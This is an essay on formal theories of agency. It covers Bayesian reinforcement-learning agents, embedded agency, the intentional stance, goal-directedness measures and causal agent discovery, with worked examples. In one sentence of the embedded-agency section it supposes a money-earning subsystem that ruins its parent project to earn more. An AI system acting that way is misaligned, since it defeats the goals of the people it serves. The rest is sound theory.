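# Formal definitions of agency and the choice of hypotheses about the world in agent theory

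## What does a formal theory of agents have to specify?

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* starts from roughly that definition. A formal theory of agents tries to express this idea mathematically. It has to specify what an agent can perceive and do, which hypotheses about the world it considers, and how its beliefs and aims together determine its action. Economics, game theory and artificial intelligence all have such theories. A very general one comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, and especially from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's work since 2000. It ignores how much computation an agent needs, but it makes very few assumptions about the world, which may have infinitely many states, may hide most of them from the agent, and may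 make some mistakes irreversible.

### Actions, observations and rewards

Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the world returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a number $r_t$, the reward. (Since the agent sees the reward too, one can treat it as part of what the agent observes.) Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, offers a robot as an example. Its actions move motors and send data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. Everything before step $t$ forms the history:

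$$h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$$

A policy $\pi$ gives each action a probability, $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$, after every possible history. An environment $\nu$ gives each percept a probability, $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$, given the history and the agent's latest action. Both may depend on the whole past, so an environment can include a door that opens only if the agent knocked on it nine hundred steps ago.

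The agent wants as much reward as possible over an unending future, and a plain sum of rewards could be infinite. Each step therefore gets a weight $\gamma_t$, the discount, and the weights have a finite total. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the sum of the weights from step $t$ onwards. The value of a policy in an environment is then the expected discounted reward from now on:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big]$$

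The most common choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for a constant $\gamma$ below 1. A larger $\gamma$ makes the agent more patient. Nine tenths of the total weight lies within the next 22 steps when $\gamma = 0.9$, and within the next four when $\gamma = 0.5$.

### Beliefs, and a choice between two levers

An agent that knew its environment would only have to plan. The interesting agent does not know it. A hypothesis is one candidate environment $\nu$, and the hypothesis class $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all candidates to which the agent gives some weight. The weights it starts with, $w(\nu)$, are its prior; they are all positive and add up to one. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write the rest in two lines. The agent predicts with the weighted mixture $\xi$ of its hypotheses, and after each percept it rescales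 every weight by how well that hypothesis did compared with the mixture:

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}a_te_t) = w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}$$

The second line is Bayesian updating. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest value when the mixture stands in for the unknown world:

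$$\pi^*_\xi \in \arg\max_\pi V^\pi_\xi$$

If the agent looks ahead only as far as step $m$, one can write out its next action in full:

$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma_k r_k\Big)\prod_{i=t}^{m}\xi(e_i \mid h_{<i}a_i)$$

At every future step, the agent averages over what the world may return and then assumes that it will choose well, using whatever it has learned by then. Because the formula alternates these two operations, it accounts for the value of information, and the agent needs no separate instruction to explore.

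An agent faces a machine with two levers. Each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0, which is all the agent observes. The left lever gives 1 with probability 0.9 under hypothesis A and 0.3 under hypothesis B. The right lever gives 1 with probability 0.5 under both. With a prior of 0.5 on each hypothesis, the mixture probability of getting 1 from the left lever is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, against 0.5 for the right, so the agent pulls left. If it then gets 0, it has observed an outcome that had probability 0.4 under the mixture.

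| Hypothesis | Weight before | Probability of no payout | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.125 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.4 = 0.875 |

The left lever's chance of giving a reward is now 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.3 = 0.375. For the next pull alone, the right lever is better by 0.125. But pulling the left lever again would also give the agent information, and whether that is worth the lower chance of an immediate reward depends on how much the agent values later rewards.

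Let $\gamma$ be 0.5. Even if one more pull on the left would reveal which hypothesis is true, the information would help only if A holds, which has a probability of one eighth. In that case every later pull earns 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the discounted gains come to 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.4. The expected gain is an eighth of that, or 0.05, which is less than the 0.125 the agent expects to lose by pulling left once, so it goes right. It then stays there for good, because A and B agree about the right lever and pulling it can't change their weights. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the agent pulls left again, because at least one plan that starts on the left beats always pulling right, by about 0.07. In that plan, the agent stays left for good if the next two pulls both win and switches to the right for good as soon as one loses.

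### What realizability buys

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment, $\mu$, is in the hypothesis class. Leike makes this assumption throughout and considers it weak when the class is large, such as the class of all computable environments.

A simple case shows why it is useful. Suppose the agent has 1,024 hypotheses of equal weight, each of which fixes every observation with certainty, and one of them is true. The agent always guesses the observation with the highest probability under its mixture. Whenever the guess is wrong, the actual observation had a probability of at most one half, so the update at least doubles the weight of the true hypothesis. A weight of 1/1,024 can double only ten times before it reaches one, so the agent makes at most ten mistakes in total.

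With chance in the world the bookkeeping is harder, but the reason is the same: the mixture never gives any course of events less than $w(\mu)$ times its true probability. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this is enough for convergence. With probability one, the mixture's forecast of the entire future approaches the true one. The world does not have to be stable or repetitive for this to hold, which is why Meulemans and colleagues can apply the theorem to worlds full of other agents that are themselves learning. (Game theorists call the condition a "grain of truth".)

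The guarantee covers only the path that the agent actually takes. If A is true of the levers, the first pull on the left still fails one time in ten, and the impatient agent then switches to the right lever forever. Its forecasts there are perfect, but it never pulls the left lever again, so no evidence corrects its wrong opinion of that lever, and it earns 0.4 less per pull on average. Leike states that a Bayesian agent learns the value of its own policy, which may be far from optimal.

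Without realizability, the guarantees are much weaker. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that one comparative guarantee survives. The logarithm of the probability that the mixture gave to what happened is never more than $\log(1/w(\nu))$ below that of any hypothesis $\nu$. But the weights may oscillate forever, and the probabilities may be badly calibrated. Both faults occur if an agent predicts a fair coin using only two hypotheses, one that the coin lands heads two times in three and the other that it lands heads one time in three. Every head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis and every tail halves them, so the logarithm of the odds follows a random walk. The agent will swing endlessly between near-certainty that the coin favours heads and near-certainty that it favours tails. Adding the hypothesis that the coin is fair would fix this.

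### Programs and halting

The obvious precaution is to make the class of hypotheses as large as possible, which this theory usually does by letting every hypothesis be a program. A program is a finite list of instructions for an idealised computer with unlimited memory. As a hypothesis, it reads the agent's actions one at a time and prints percepts, possibly using random bits. A program halts on an input if it stops after finitely many steps. A program that never halts may be stuck in a loop, or it may keep doing useful work forever.

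No algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input, though the question is easy for many individual programs. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the standard short proof. If there were such an algorithm, we could use it to build a program $q$ that takes the text of any program $p$ and checks whether $p$ halts when given its own text. If $p$ halts, $q$ loops forever; if $p$ does not, $q$ halts. When given its own text, $q$ would then halt if and only if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so the algorithm cannot exist.

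Stephen Kleene gave this proof in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Many textbooks credit the proof to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu show that neither the proof nor the word "halt" appears there. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and he proved that no algorithm can decide whether a machine will keep printing digits forever. That is arguably the better question for a theory of prediction, since a hypothesis is useful only while it keeps printing. Suppose a program prints a digit each time it finds another pair of primes that differ by two. If it has printed nothing for a long time, neither an observer nor the agent's designer can tell whether another digit will come. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) conclude in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probabilities,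 meaning ones that always add up to one.

### Alexei and Emmy

Everything so far puts the agent on one side and the world on the other, with only actions and percepts passing between them. This picture is called Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, apply the label to AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent and the best-known Bayes-optimal policy over programs, because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. The picture is accurate for a chess program but false for a robot, because the robot's computer is part of the physical world and can be damaged, for example if someone drops it.

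Demski and Garrabrant contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only on the screen and affects it only through the controller, he can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy is "playing real life". She is inside the world that she wants to change, and they list four things that make her case harder:

- She has no well-defined channels for input and output.
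- She is smaller than her environment.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself.
- She consists of the same kind of parts as the rest of the world.

Without these channels, it is unclear what it means for an agent to choose. For example, Emmy wants money and can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten, then taking the five has probability zero, and calculating her expected payoff given that she takes it requires dividing by zero. An agent that reasons by formal proof may even take the five because it has proved that if it takes the ten, it will get nothing. The proven statement is then true, because the agent does not take the ten and a conditional with a false premise is always true.

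Emmy's size undermines realizability, because she cannot store even one fully detailed hypothesis about a world that contains her, let alone a large class of them. Even apart from her size, if she maps an unfinished road and the builders will read her map and deliberately build the road differently, no map she draws can be right. Her ability to improve herself raises the question of how she can trust a smarter successor to keep her goals. And because she is made of parts, one of them may start to pursue its own aim. For example, a subsystem that she set up to earn money for a project might ruin the project in order to earn more.

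Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI is rational only because it is far bigger than the world it has to learn, which Emmy cannot be. Every theory idealises, and their objection is not that nobody can run AIXI. They also point out a gap in this argument from size, since a small agent might have the true laws of physics and the true starting conditions as its hypothesis, yet be able to work out their consequences only roughly. But such an agent does not know what its own hypothesis predicts, and Bayesian updating needs those predictions.

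### Two separate questions

The loop of actions and observations presupposes an agent but does not determine which systems are agents, because any rule from histories to actions counts as a policy, including "always pull left" and whatever a stone does. Philosophers have not settled which systems are agents. On the standard theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a being acts when its desires, beliefs and intentions cause its behaviour in the right way. This seems to exclude simple organisms that arguably act without representing anything. Daniel Dennett takes a more permissive view, on which it is appropriate to ascribe mental states, and agency with them, wherever doing so predicts behaviour well.

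A formal theory of agents also has to specify what an agent's hypotheses can be. They may be programs, programs with access to a more powerful device, or sets of probability distributions, as in infra-Bayesianism. The choice determines which games Alexei can learn to play. For Emmy, it also determines whether she can consider hypotheses in which she is part of the world. If she can, the theory needs a definition of agency to identify her as the agent, because a hypothesis that contains Emmy describes her as a piece of computation or a physical region like any other.

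## Can agency be defined by how well beliefs and goals explain behaviour?

Dennett's permissive view of agency rests on the intentional stance, a method of prediction he described in *Intentional Systems* (1971). You treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People do this to one another all the time. When two children pull at opposite ends of a toy, we can tell that both want it without knowing any neuroscience.

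We can also predict things using the physical stance or the design stance. The physical stance uses the laws of nature and suits a rock sliding down a slope. The design stance assumes that an object will work as its maker intended, which is how most people use a computer without thinking about its circuits. According to jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), a detailed summary of Dennett's position, Dennett holds that anything the intentional stance reliably predicts has beliefs. He denies that any further test separates systems that really have beliefs from systems that we merely find it convenient to describe that way. On this view, even a thermostat has perhaps half a dozen beliefs.

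Predictability depends on who is predicting. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) imagines Martians who can calculate what every particle in human society will do. They would not need beliefs and desires to predict human behaviour, but they would miss a pattern in it. A human who hears a man promise to be home for dinner knows roughly where he will be at seven, and the Martians could not explain why a prediction that took so little calculation succeeded. The pattern is there in the man's behaviour whichever road he takes, but only someone who adopts the intentional stance can see it. Dennett therefore takes a position between the view that having a belief is a plain internal fact, like having a virus, and the view that it is a matter of interpretation, like having style.

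"Reliably predicts" is vague, though, unless we specify what the predictions must be better than and which beliefs and goals can be used to make them. The formal versions of the intentional stance differ mainly in these two choices.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a contest between two kinds of description. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent is a goal together with a policy that pursues it, usually well, in some environment. Any system can be described either way, so they calculate how probable each kind of description makes the behaviour that an observer has seen. Write $x$ for the inputs and $y$ for the outputs. Each kind gets a weighted mixture, over devices $d$ or over utility functions $u$ (which score outcomes):

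$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x) \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

Real agents make mistakes, so the policy $\pi_u$ takes a best action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other action with probability $\epsilon$, and the formula averages over all error rates from 0 to 1. For $T$ choices between two actions, of which only one is best each time, a record with $k$ best choices has probability

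$$\pi_u(y \mid x) = \int_0^1 (1-\epsilon)^k\,\epsilon^{T-k}\,d\epsilon = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}}$$

Suppose an experimenter puts a robot at six junctions in turn, and each time it goes left or right. An observer considers two goals, reaching a charger and reaching an exit, and gives them equal weight. Each goal calls for three left turns and three right turns, and the two agree at four of the six junctions. Each junction has a sign of a different colour. A device reacts only to the colour. For each colour it has some fixed probability of turning left, and the observer treats all values of that probability as equally likely.

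The robot takes the best turn for the charger all six times. The probability of this record is 1/7 under the charger goal and 1/105 under the exit goal, which fits only four of the turns. The agent mixture averages the two, giving 0.076. Under the device mixture, each turn has probability 1/2 because each colour is new, so the record has probability 1/64, or 0.016. If the agent and device mixtures are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the robot is an agent is 0.83.

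Suppose instead that all the signs are red and the robot turns left six times. Each goal fits three of the six turns and gives the record a probability of 1/140, or 0.007. The device mixture has only one colour to account for, and gives six identical reactions to it a probability of 1/7, or 0.143. The probability that the robot is an agent falls to 0.05. A goal explains behaviour better than a device description when it accounts for many reactions that the device description would have to list one at a time.

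Under this definition, agency has little to do with how a system works inside. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo counts as an agent even though it takes in a board and outputs a move without planning, because "it wants to win" is a much shorter explanation of its behaviour than a list of its numerical weights. A falling stone does not count, because Newton's laws explain its parabolic path and a desire to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

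Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device could see only the type of cell in front of it and remember its last move. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of each path, so lower numbers mean a better fit, and a difference of 7 means odds of about a thousand to one.

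| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Most of these results match intuition, including the clumsy route, which still counts as an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach. The route that changes target counts as an agent's only because that trial used an agent model with a small chance of switching goals. Without that chance, the agent figure is 92.14 and the route counts as a device's.

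The method classifies the random path as a device with probability 0.92, but guessing uniformly among the four moves would have given a loss of only about 138.6, so neither description was useful. The method can't reject both descriptions because it only compares them with each other. The wall-follower might have been explained better as an agent if the list of goals had included "avoid walls".

### Beliefs that fit a machine

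In those experiments the observer supplies the environment and asks only about the goal. But a mouse that digs in an empty corner may be acting sensibly if it believes there is cheese there. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, therefore attribute the goal and the beliefs together. Their central object, a teleo-environment, takes in the system's actions and returns sensor values, like any environment. At every step it also signals success or no success, but the system cannot see this signal. The goal is to make success happen at least once.

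A teleo-environment is a permissible attribution if the system's policy is optimal for it, meaning that no other policy has a higher chance of at least one success. It represents the world as the system supposedly takes it to be, so it need not resemble the real one. This test depends only on the system's outward behaviour. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) applies a similar consistency test to a machine's internal states, checking whether they encode beliefs about the hidden part of some problem and whether the machine acts optimally on those beliefs.

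The way attributed beliefs should change as a system learns differs slightly from ordinary Bayesian updating. McGregor and colleagues give an example in which the goal is to succeed at least once. On its first step, the system either succeeds and enters environment X, with probability 0.9, or fails and enters environment Y. Its sensors cannot tell the two apart. Action A brings another success in X, and action B brings the first success in Y. A Bayesian who cared about succeeding from now on would be 90% sure of X and choose A. But choosing A gives a total chance of 0.9 of at least one success, while choosing B guarantees one, because a system in X has already succeeded. An optimal system therefore chooses B, as if it were sure of being in Y.

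The general theorem is that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any possible exchange of actions and sensor values, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated teleo-environment. The update conditions on what the system did and sensed, and also on success not having happened yet, even when it has. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. We can use ordinary Bayesian updating instead if we rewrite the original attribution so that success can happen only once. The system is then 90% sure of X and indifferent to what happens there. The rewriting doesn't change any policy's chance of success, so behaviour can't be evidence for one account over the other.

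All this assumes that the system is optimal among all policies. Real systems have limited memory and computing power, so one might require only that a system's policy be the best available within those limits. The updating rule can then fail, as in a simple version of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from game theory. A driver passes two identical-looking exits, needs the second, and cannot remember whether one has already gone by. Always exiting means leaving at the first, and never exiting means missing both, but exiting with probability $p$ succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$. This is highest, at one quarter, when $p$ is one half, so the best policy for a driver with no memory is to toss a coin at every exit.

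Suppose the driver has passed the first exit. In the updated teleo-environment, only the right exit remains, and the best policy, even for someone with no memory, is to always take it. The driver still tosses a coin, so the updated attribution no longer fits the driver's behaviour.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that value-laden filtering works for any policy that is optimal within a class if every splice of two policies in the class also belongs to the class. A splice follows one policy until a particular sequence of inputs and outputs has occurred, then switches to the other. The forgetful driver's class fails this condition because it contains "always continue" and "always exit" but not "continue once, then exit", which needs a memory.

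### Degrees of goal-directedness

A mouse that finds the cheese four times in five is not optimal, but its behaviour is surely directed at the cheese to some degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better than random guessing you can predict a policy from a goal and a level of competence at it.

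The setting is a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each value of a variable given its direct causes. Someone picks out one or more variables $D$ as decisions and a utility function $U$. For every expected utility that some policy can attain, take the most random policy that attains exactly that much. (Randomness here means entropy, and choosing the most random policy avoids building in any assumption beyond the goal and the competence.) These policies form the set $\Pi_U$, and MEG uses whichever of them predicts the actual policy $\pi$ best:

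$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\Big)\Big]$$

$\text{Pa}_D$ stands for the direct causes of the decision, such as what the mouse can see, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ for the number of options.

In MacDermott and colleagues' running example, cheese lies to the left or the right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse sees it and moves. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the best predictor in the set also gives that move probability 0.8, and its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A predictor that gives each direction probability 0.5 scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum, 0.69, and one that moves at random gets 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese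 also gets 0.69, because the goal predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse's score a negative sign.

When the goal is unknown, one can take the maximum score over a class of utility functions, such as all functions of some chosen target variables. Rescaling a utility function does not change the score, and a policy that cannot affect the utility always scores zero.

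MEG assumes a causal model in which someone has already divided the world into variables and chosen which are decisions and which are possible targets. The algorithms for computing MEG can work without an explicit diagram, but they need to run other policies in the same environment, so a recording of the system's behaviour is not enough. The score also reflects only the situations that the policy encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move can therefore reach different parts of the world and receive very different scores.

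MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the way and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. When they mixed more random moves into a good policy, its score fell towards zero, as it should. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge and scored the best policy each time. The score for the true goal fell, because more policies do well at an easy goal, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. (The score $g$ in infra-Bayesian theory is similarly based on how rarely a random policy would do as well.) But when the algorithm searched for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked like that of an agent that wanted only those.

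### The trouble with allowing any goal

If a system counted as an agent whenever its behaviour was optimal for some goal, every deterministic system would be an agent. For any such system, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which the system does what it actually does, and 0 to all others. A stone in a field, for example, does what a perfect agent would do if its only goal were to lie in that field.

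McGregor and colleagues prove a version of this. Every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some teleo-environment, such as one in which any deviation makes success permanently impossible. A random policy is never the only optimal one, because whenever it is optimal, so are the deterministic policies it mixes. It still has permissible attributions, at least one being a world in which nothing the system does affects success. So their definition fails the test as a way of picking out agents, which they accept. They present the framework as an account of what one may consistently attribute, and admit that it cannot rank a sensible attribution above a silly one.

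They also argue that their theorem casts doubt on using behaviour to distinguish agents from devices. The theorem does rule out any test that only checks whether a suitable goal exists. But Bayesian comparison measures how much probability the goals gave to the behaviour before anyone saw it, so it penalises tailoring a goal to each behaviour.

The observer of the robot at the six junctions could admit every possible pattern of left and right turns as a goal, 64 in all, with equal weights. For each $k$ from 0 to 6, $\binom{6}{k}$ goals agree with the robot on $k$ turns, and each gives the record a probability of $1/\big(7\binom{6}{k}\big)$. Each value of $k$ therefore contributes 1/7, the seven contributions sum to 1, and multiplying by the weight gives 1/64, whatever the robot did. With six different signs, the device mixture also gives 1/64, so the probability of an agent falls from 0.83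 to one half. Admitting every goal makes the agent description useless. This is better than favouring it whatever the robot does, but it shows that the earlier result depended on a short list of goals.

A longer list can work if complicated goals get less weight. Orseau and colleagues consider the Solomonoff prior, which gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so "reach the charger" gets much more weight than an arbitrary list of turns. But the devices then include an interpreter, a program that reads a goal and works out the best actions, so any agent is also a device consisting of this interpreter plus a goal. The agent description can therefore be shorter than the device description by at most the length of the interpreter, however long the observer watches.

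To prevent this, they suggest penalising devices for computing time as well. But their scheme doesn't penalise agents for the computing time they spend planning, so everything may now look like an agent. They therefore propose increasing the penalty on goals again, for example by changing a goal's weight from $2^{-\ell}$ to $2^{-2\ell}$. It is hard to see why the factor should be 2.

MacDermott and colleagues restrict the goals instead. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, reaches the cheese half the time. No utility function over the cheese predicts the mouse's behaviour better than a coin toss does, so its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) with respect to the cheese is 0. Its MEG with respect to its own movements is 0.69, the maximum, because a utility function that rewards going left predicts them perfectly. They conclude that the target variables should exclude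 the system's actions, and that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative.

Leaving out actions does not fully solve the problem, because other variables can carry the same information. If the target is the square where the mouse ends up, the always-left mouse scores 0.69 again. It may like the left-hand square, or it may only be able to turn one way. MacDermott and colleagues recommend reading a score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides. A low score therefore does not show the absence of a goal, since researchers may not have measured the right variable.

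### In the eye of the beholder?

Both remedies require someone to decide either how much to penalise a goal or which variables to include. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. On this view, a score describes how well a system fits a formal model that somebody chose, rather than a property of the system.

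Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are less damaging than they look. They put the mouse in a maze without cheese, or replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so that random behaviour is as good as any other. But if every policy earns the same utility, the most random policy that earns it is a coin toss, and MEG is zero, which seems right. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the score is zero in the maze without cheese, but reply that zero is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. One could equally say that behaviour in such a maze is no evidence about goals.

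Their argument from granularity is stronger. A mouse might want cheese, this piece of cheese, to stop being hungry, or to keep the cheese from another mouse, and in most mazes these goals predict the same movements. Similarly, in CliffWorld, a policy for a wide goal looked like a policy for a narrow one. Suppose a decision is irrelevant to the target once the values of some intermediate variables are known. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the policy then scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. So we often cannot use the measure to distinguish an end from the means to it.

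Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. Each mouse's choice now depends on the other's, so the arrows form a loop, which a causal Bayesian network does not allow. Game theory has models for such cases, but the computation needed to solve them grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a practical limit, and a quantity can be well defined even if computing it is impractical.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a system's goal can be identified by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for it to be recognisable from their weights, though they allow that the classifiers may have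 been the wrong kind. Results from such simple networks are weak evidence for so general a claim.

Someone who agrees that agency is relative to an observer can still hold that it is objective. Once the two goals, the six colours and the weights are fixed, the robot's 0.83 follows by arithmetic. Dennett's Martians and the Earthling do not disagree about any fact either, since the Martians could verify that a predictor with modest resources does well by ascribing beliefs to human beings. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett similarly ties the reality of a pattern to whether it permits a shorter description than listing every detail. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept most of this, since they say that a measurement reveals a relation between a system and a modelling framework. The remaining dispute is over whether any framework is privileged over the others.

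The choice of programming language can change whether a system is better described as an agent or a device. The standard argument that this choice matters little for ordinary prediction is that the shortest descriptions in two languages differ in length by at most the length of a translator between them, and this fixed difference becomes negligible with enough data. But the interpreter also limits the advantage of the agent description to a fixed number of bits, so changing the language can reverse the verdict, and further observation may not restore it. The comparison therefore has to depend partly on the observer's limits. A person with a minute to spare cannot simulate a chess program but can predict that it will take an undefended queen, so for that person the goal is a much better description.

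The choice of description also depends on its purpose. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, describes a slime mould that finds the shortest path through a maze to food. Control theorists model it as a network of feedback loops, while developmental biologists model it as many regions of a single cell, each with its own goals. Hallgren argues that each description compresses the behaviour well for the predictions that researchers in that field care about. Fixing the language and the prior settles what is true relative to them, but there still has to be a reason for choosing that language and prior.

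A description of a system's beliefs and goals may explain its behaviour so far but fail in new situations. The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised this objection in a comment on jbkjr's post. He wrote that arguments about AI risk concern what a system will do in situations nobody has observed, and that a good fit to past behaviour does not explain why the fit should continue. jbkjr agreed that expecting it to continue requires further assumptions about how the system works inside.

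Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world model with a goal. Without further assumptions, nobody can recover both from behaviour alone. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese in a maze may dislike cheese and know where it is, or it may love cheese and have its directions reversed. Both explanations always predict the same movements in this maze, but an experimenter could distinguish them by putting the cheese under the mouse's nose and seeing whether it eats.

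## Does agency depend on causes, boundaries or an internal model?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on experiments that change a system's situation to find out why it behaves as it does, such as putting cheese under a mouse's nose. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that has set its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A stone that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent in this sense, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

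### How the causal test works

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and goes left or right. The ground is icy, so with probability 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and with probability 0.25 it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice got worse and the mouse slipped with probability 0.75, the two probabilities of getting the cheese would swap, and a mouse that had learned of the change would go left.

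The ordinary variables in this model describe what happens on one occasion: the mouse's choice, the square it reaches and whether it gets the cheese. Each also has a mechanism variable, which specifies how it depends on its causes. The slipperiness of the ice is the mechanism of the mouse's position, and the mouse's decision rule is the mechanism of its choice. To run the test, an experimenter changes one mechanism, holds all the others except the decision rule fixed, and checks whether the decision rule changes. The mouse needs some way to find out about the change, such as many trials on the new ice. Otherwise it might fail to adapt only because it did not know about the change.

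Further experiments distinguish goals from means. If getting the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, so its position matters only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so if the mouse responds to changes in where the cheese tends to be, the cheese is a goal. Finally, the experimenter disconnects the choice from everything it affects. An agent has no reason to adapt a choice that has no effects, so a response that persists is not aimed at any result.

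### A thermostat, with and without its designers

Suppose a thermostat turns on a heater when a room is below 20 degrees, the temperature its occupants like, and nobody touches the dial. The ordinary variables are the thermostat's signal, the room's temperature and the occupants' comfort. Kenton and colleagues consider what happens if the heater cools the room instead. The table includes the other changes their procedure requires.

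| Change | The thermostat as it runs | The thermostat and its designers |
|---|---|---|
| "On" now cools the room | Still signals "on" when it is cold | They make it signal "on" when it is warm |
| "On" now cools the room, but the occupants are comfortable at any temperature | No change | No reason to change it |
| The occupants now like 17 degrees | Still switches at 20 | They make it switch at 17 |
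| The occupants now like 17 degrees, but the signal no longer reaches the heater | No change | No reason to change it |

Nothing changes the thermostat's rule while it runs, so it makes no decisions and is not an agent. Once the model includes designers who know about changes to the heater and to the occupants' tastes, the rule can respond to both. It responds to the heater only while temperature affects comfort, and to tastes as long as the signal has an effect. Under the test, the signal therefore counts as a decision and comfort as its goal, and the agent is the thermostat together with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not, because it no longer adapts after training.

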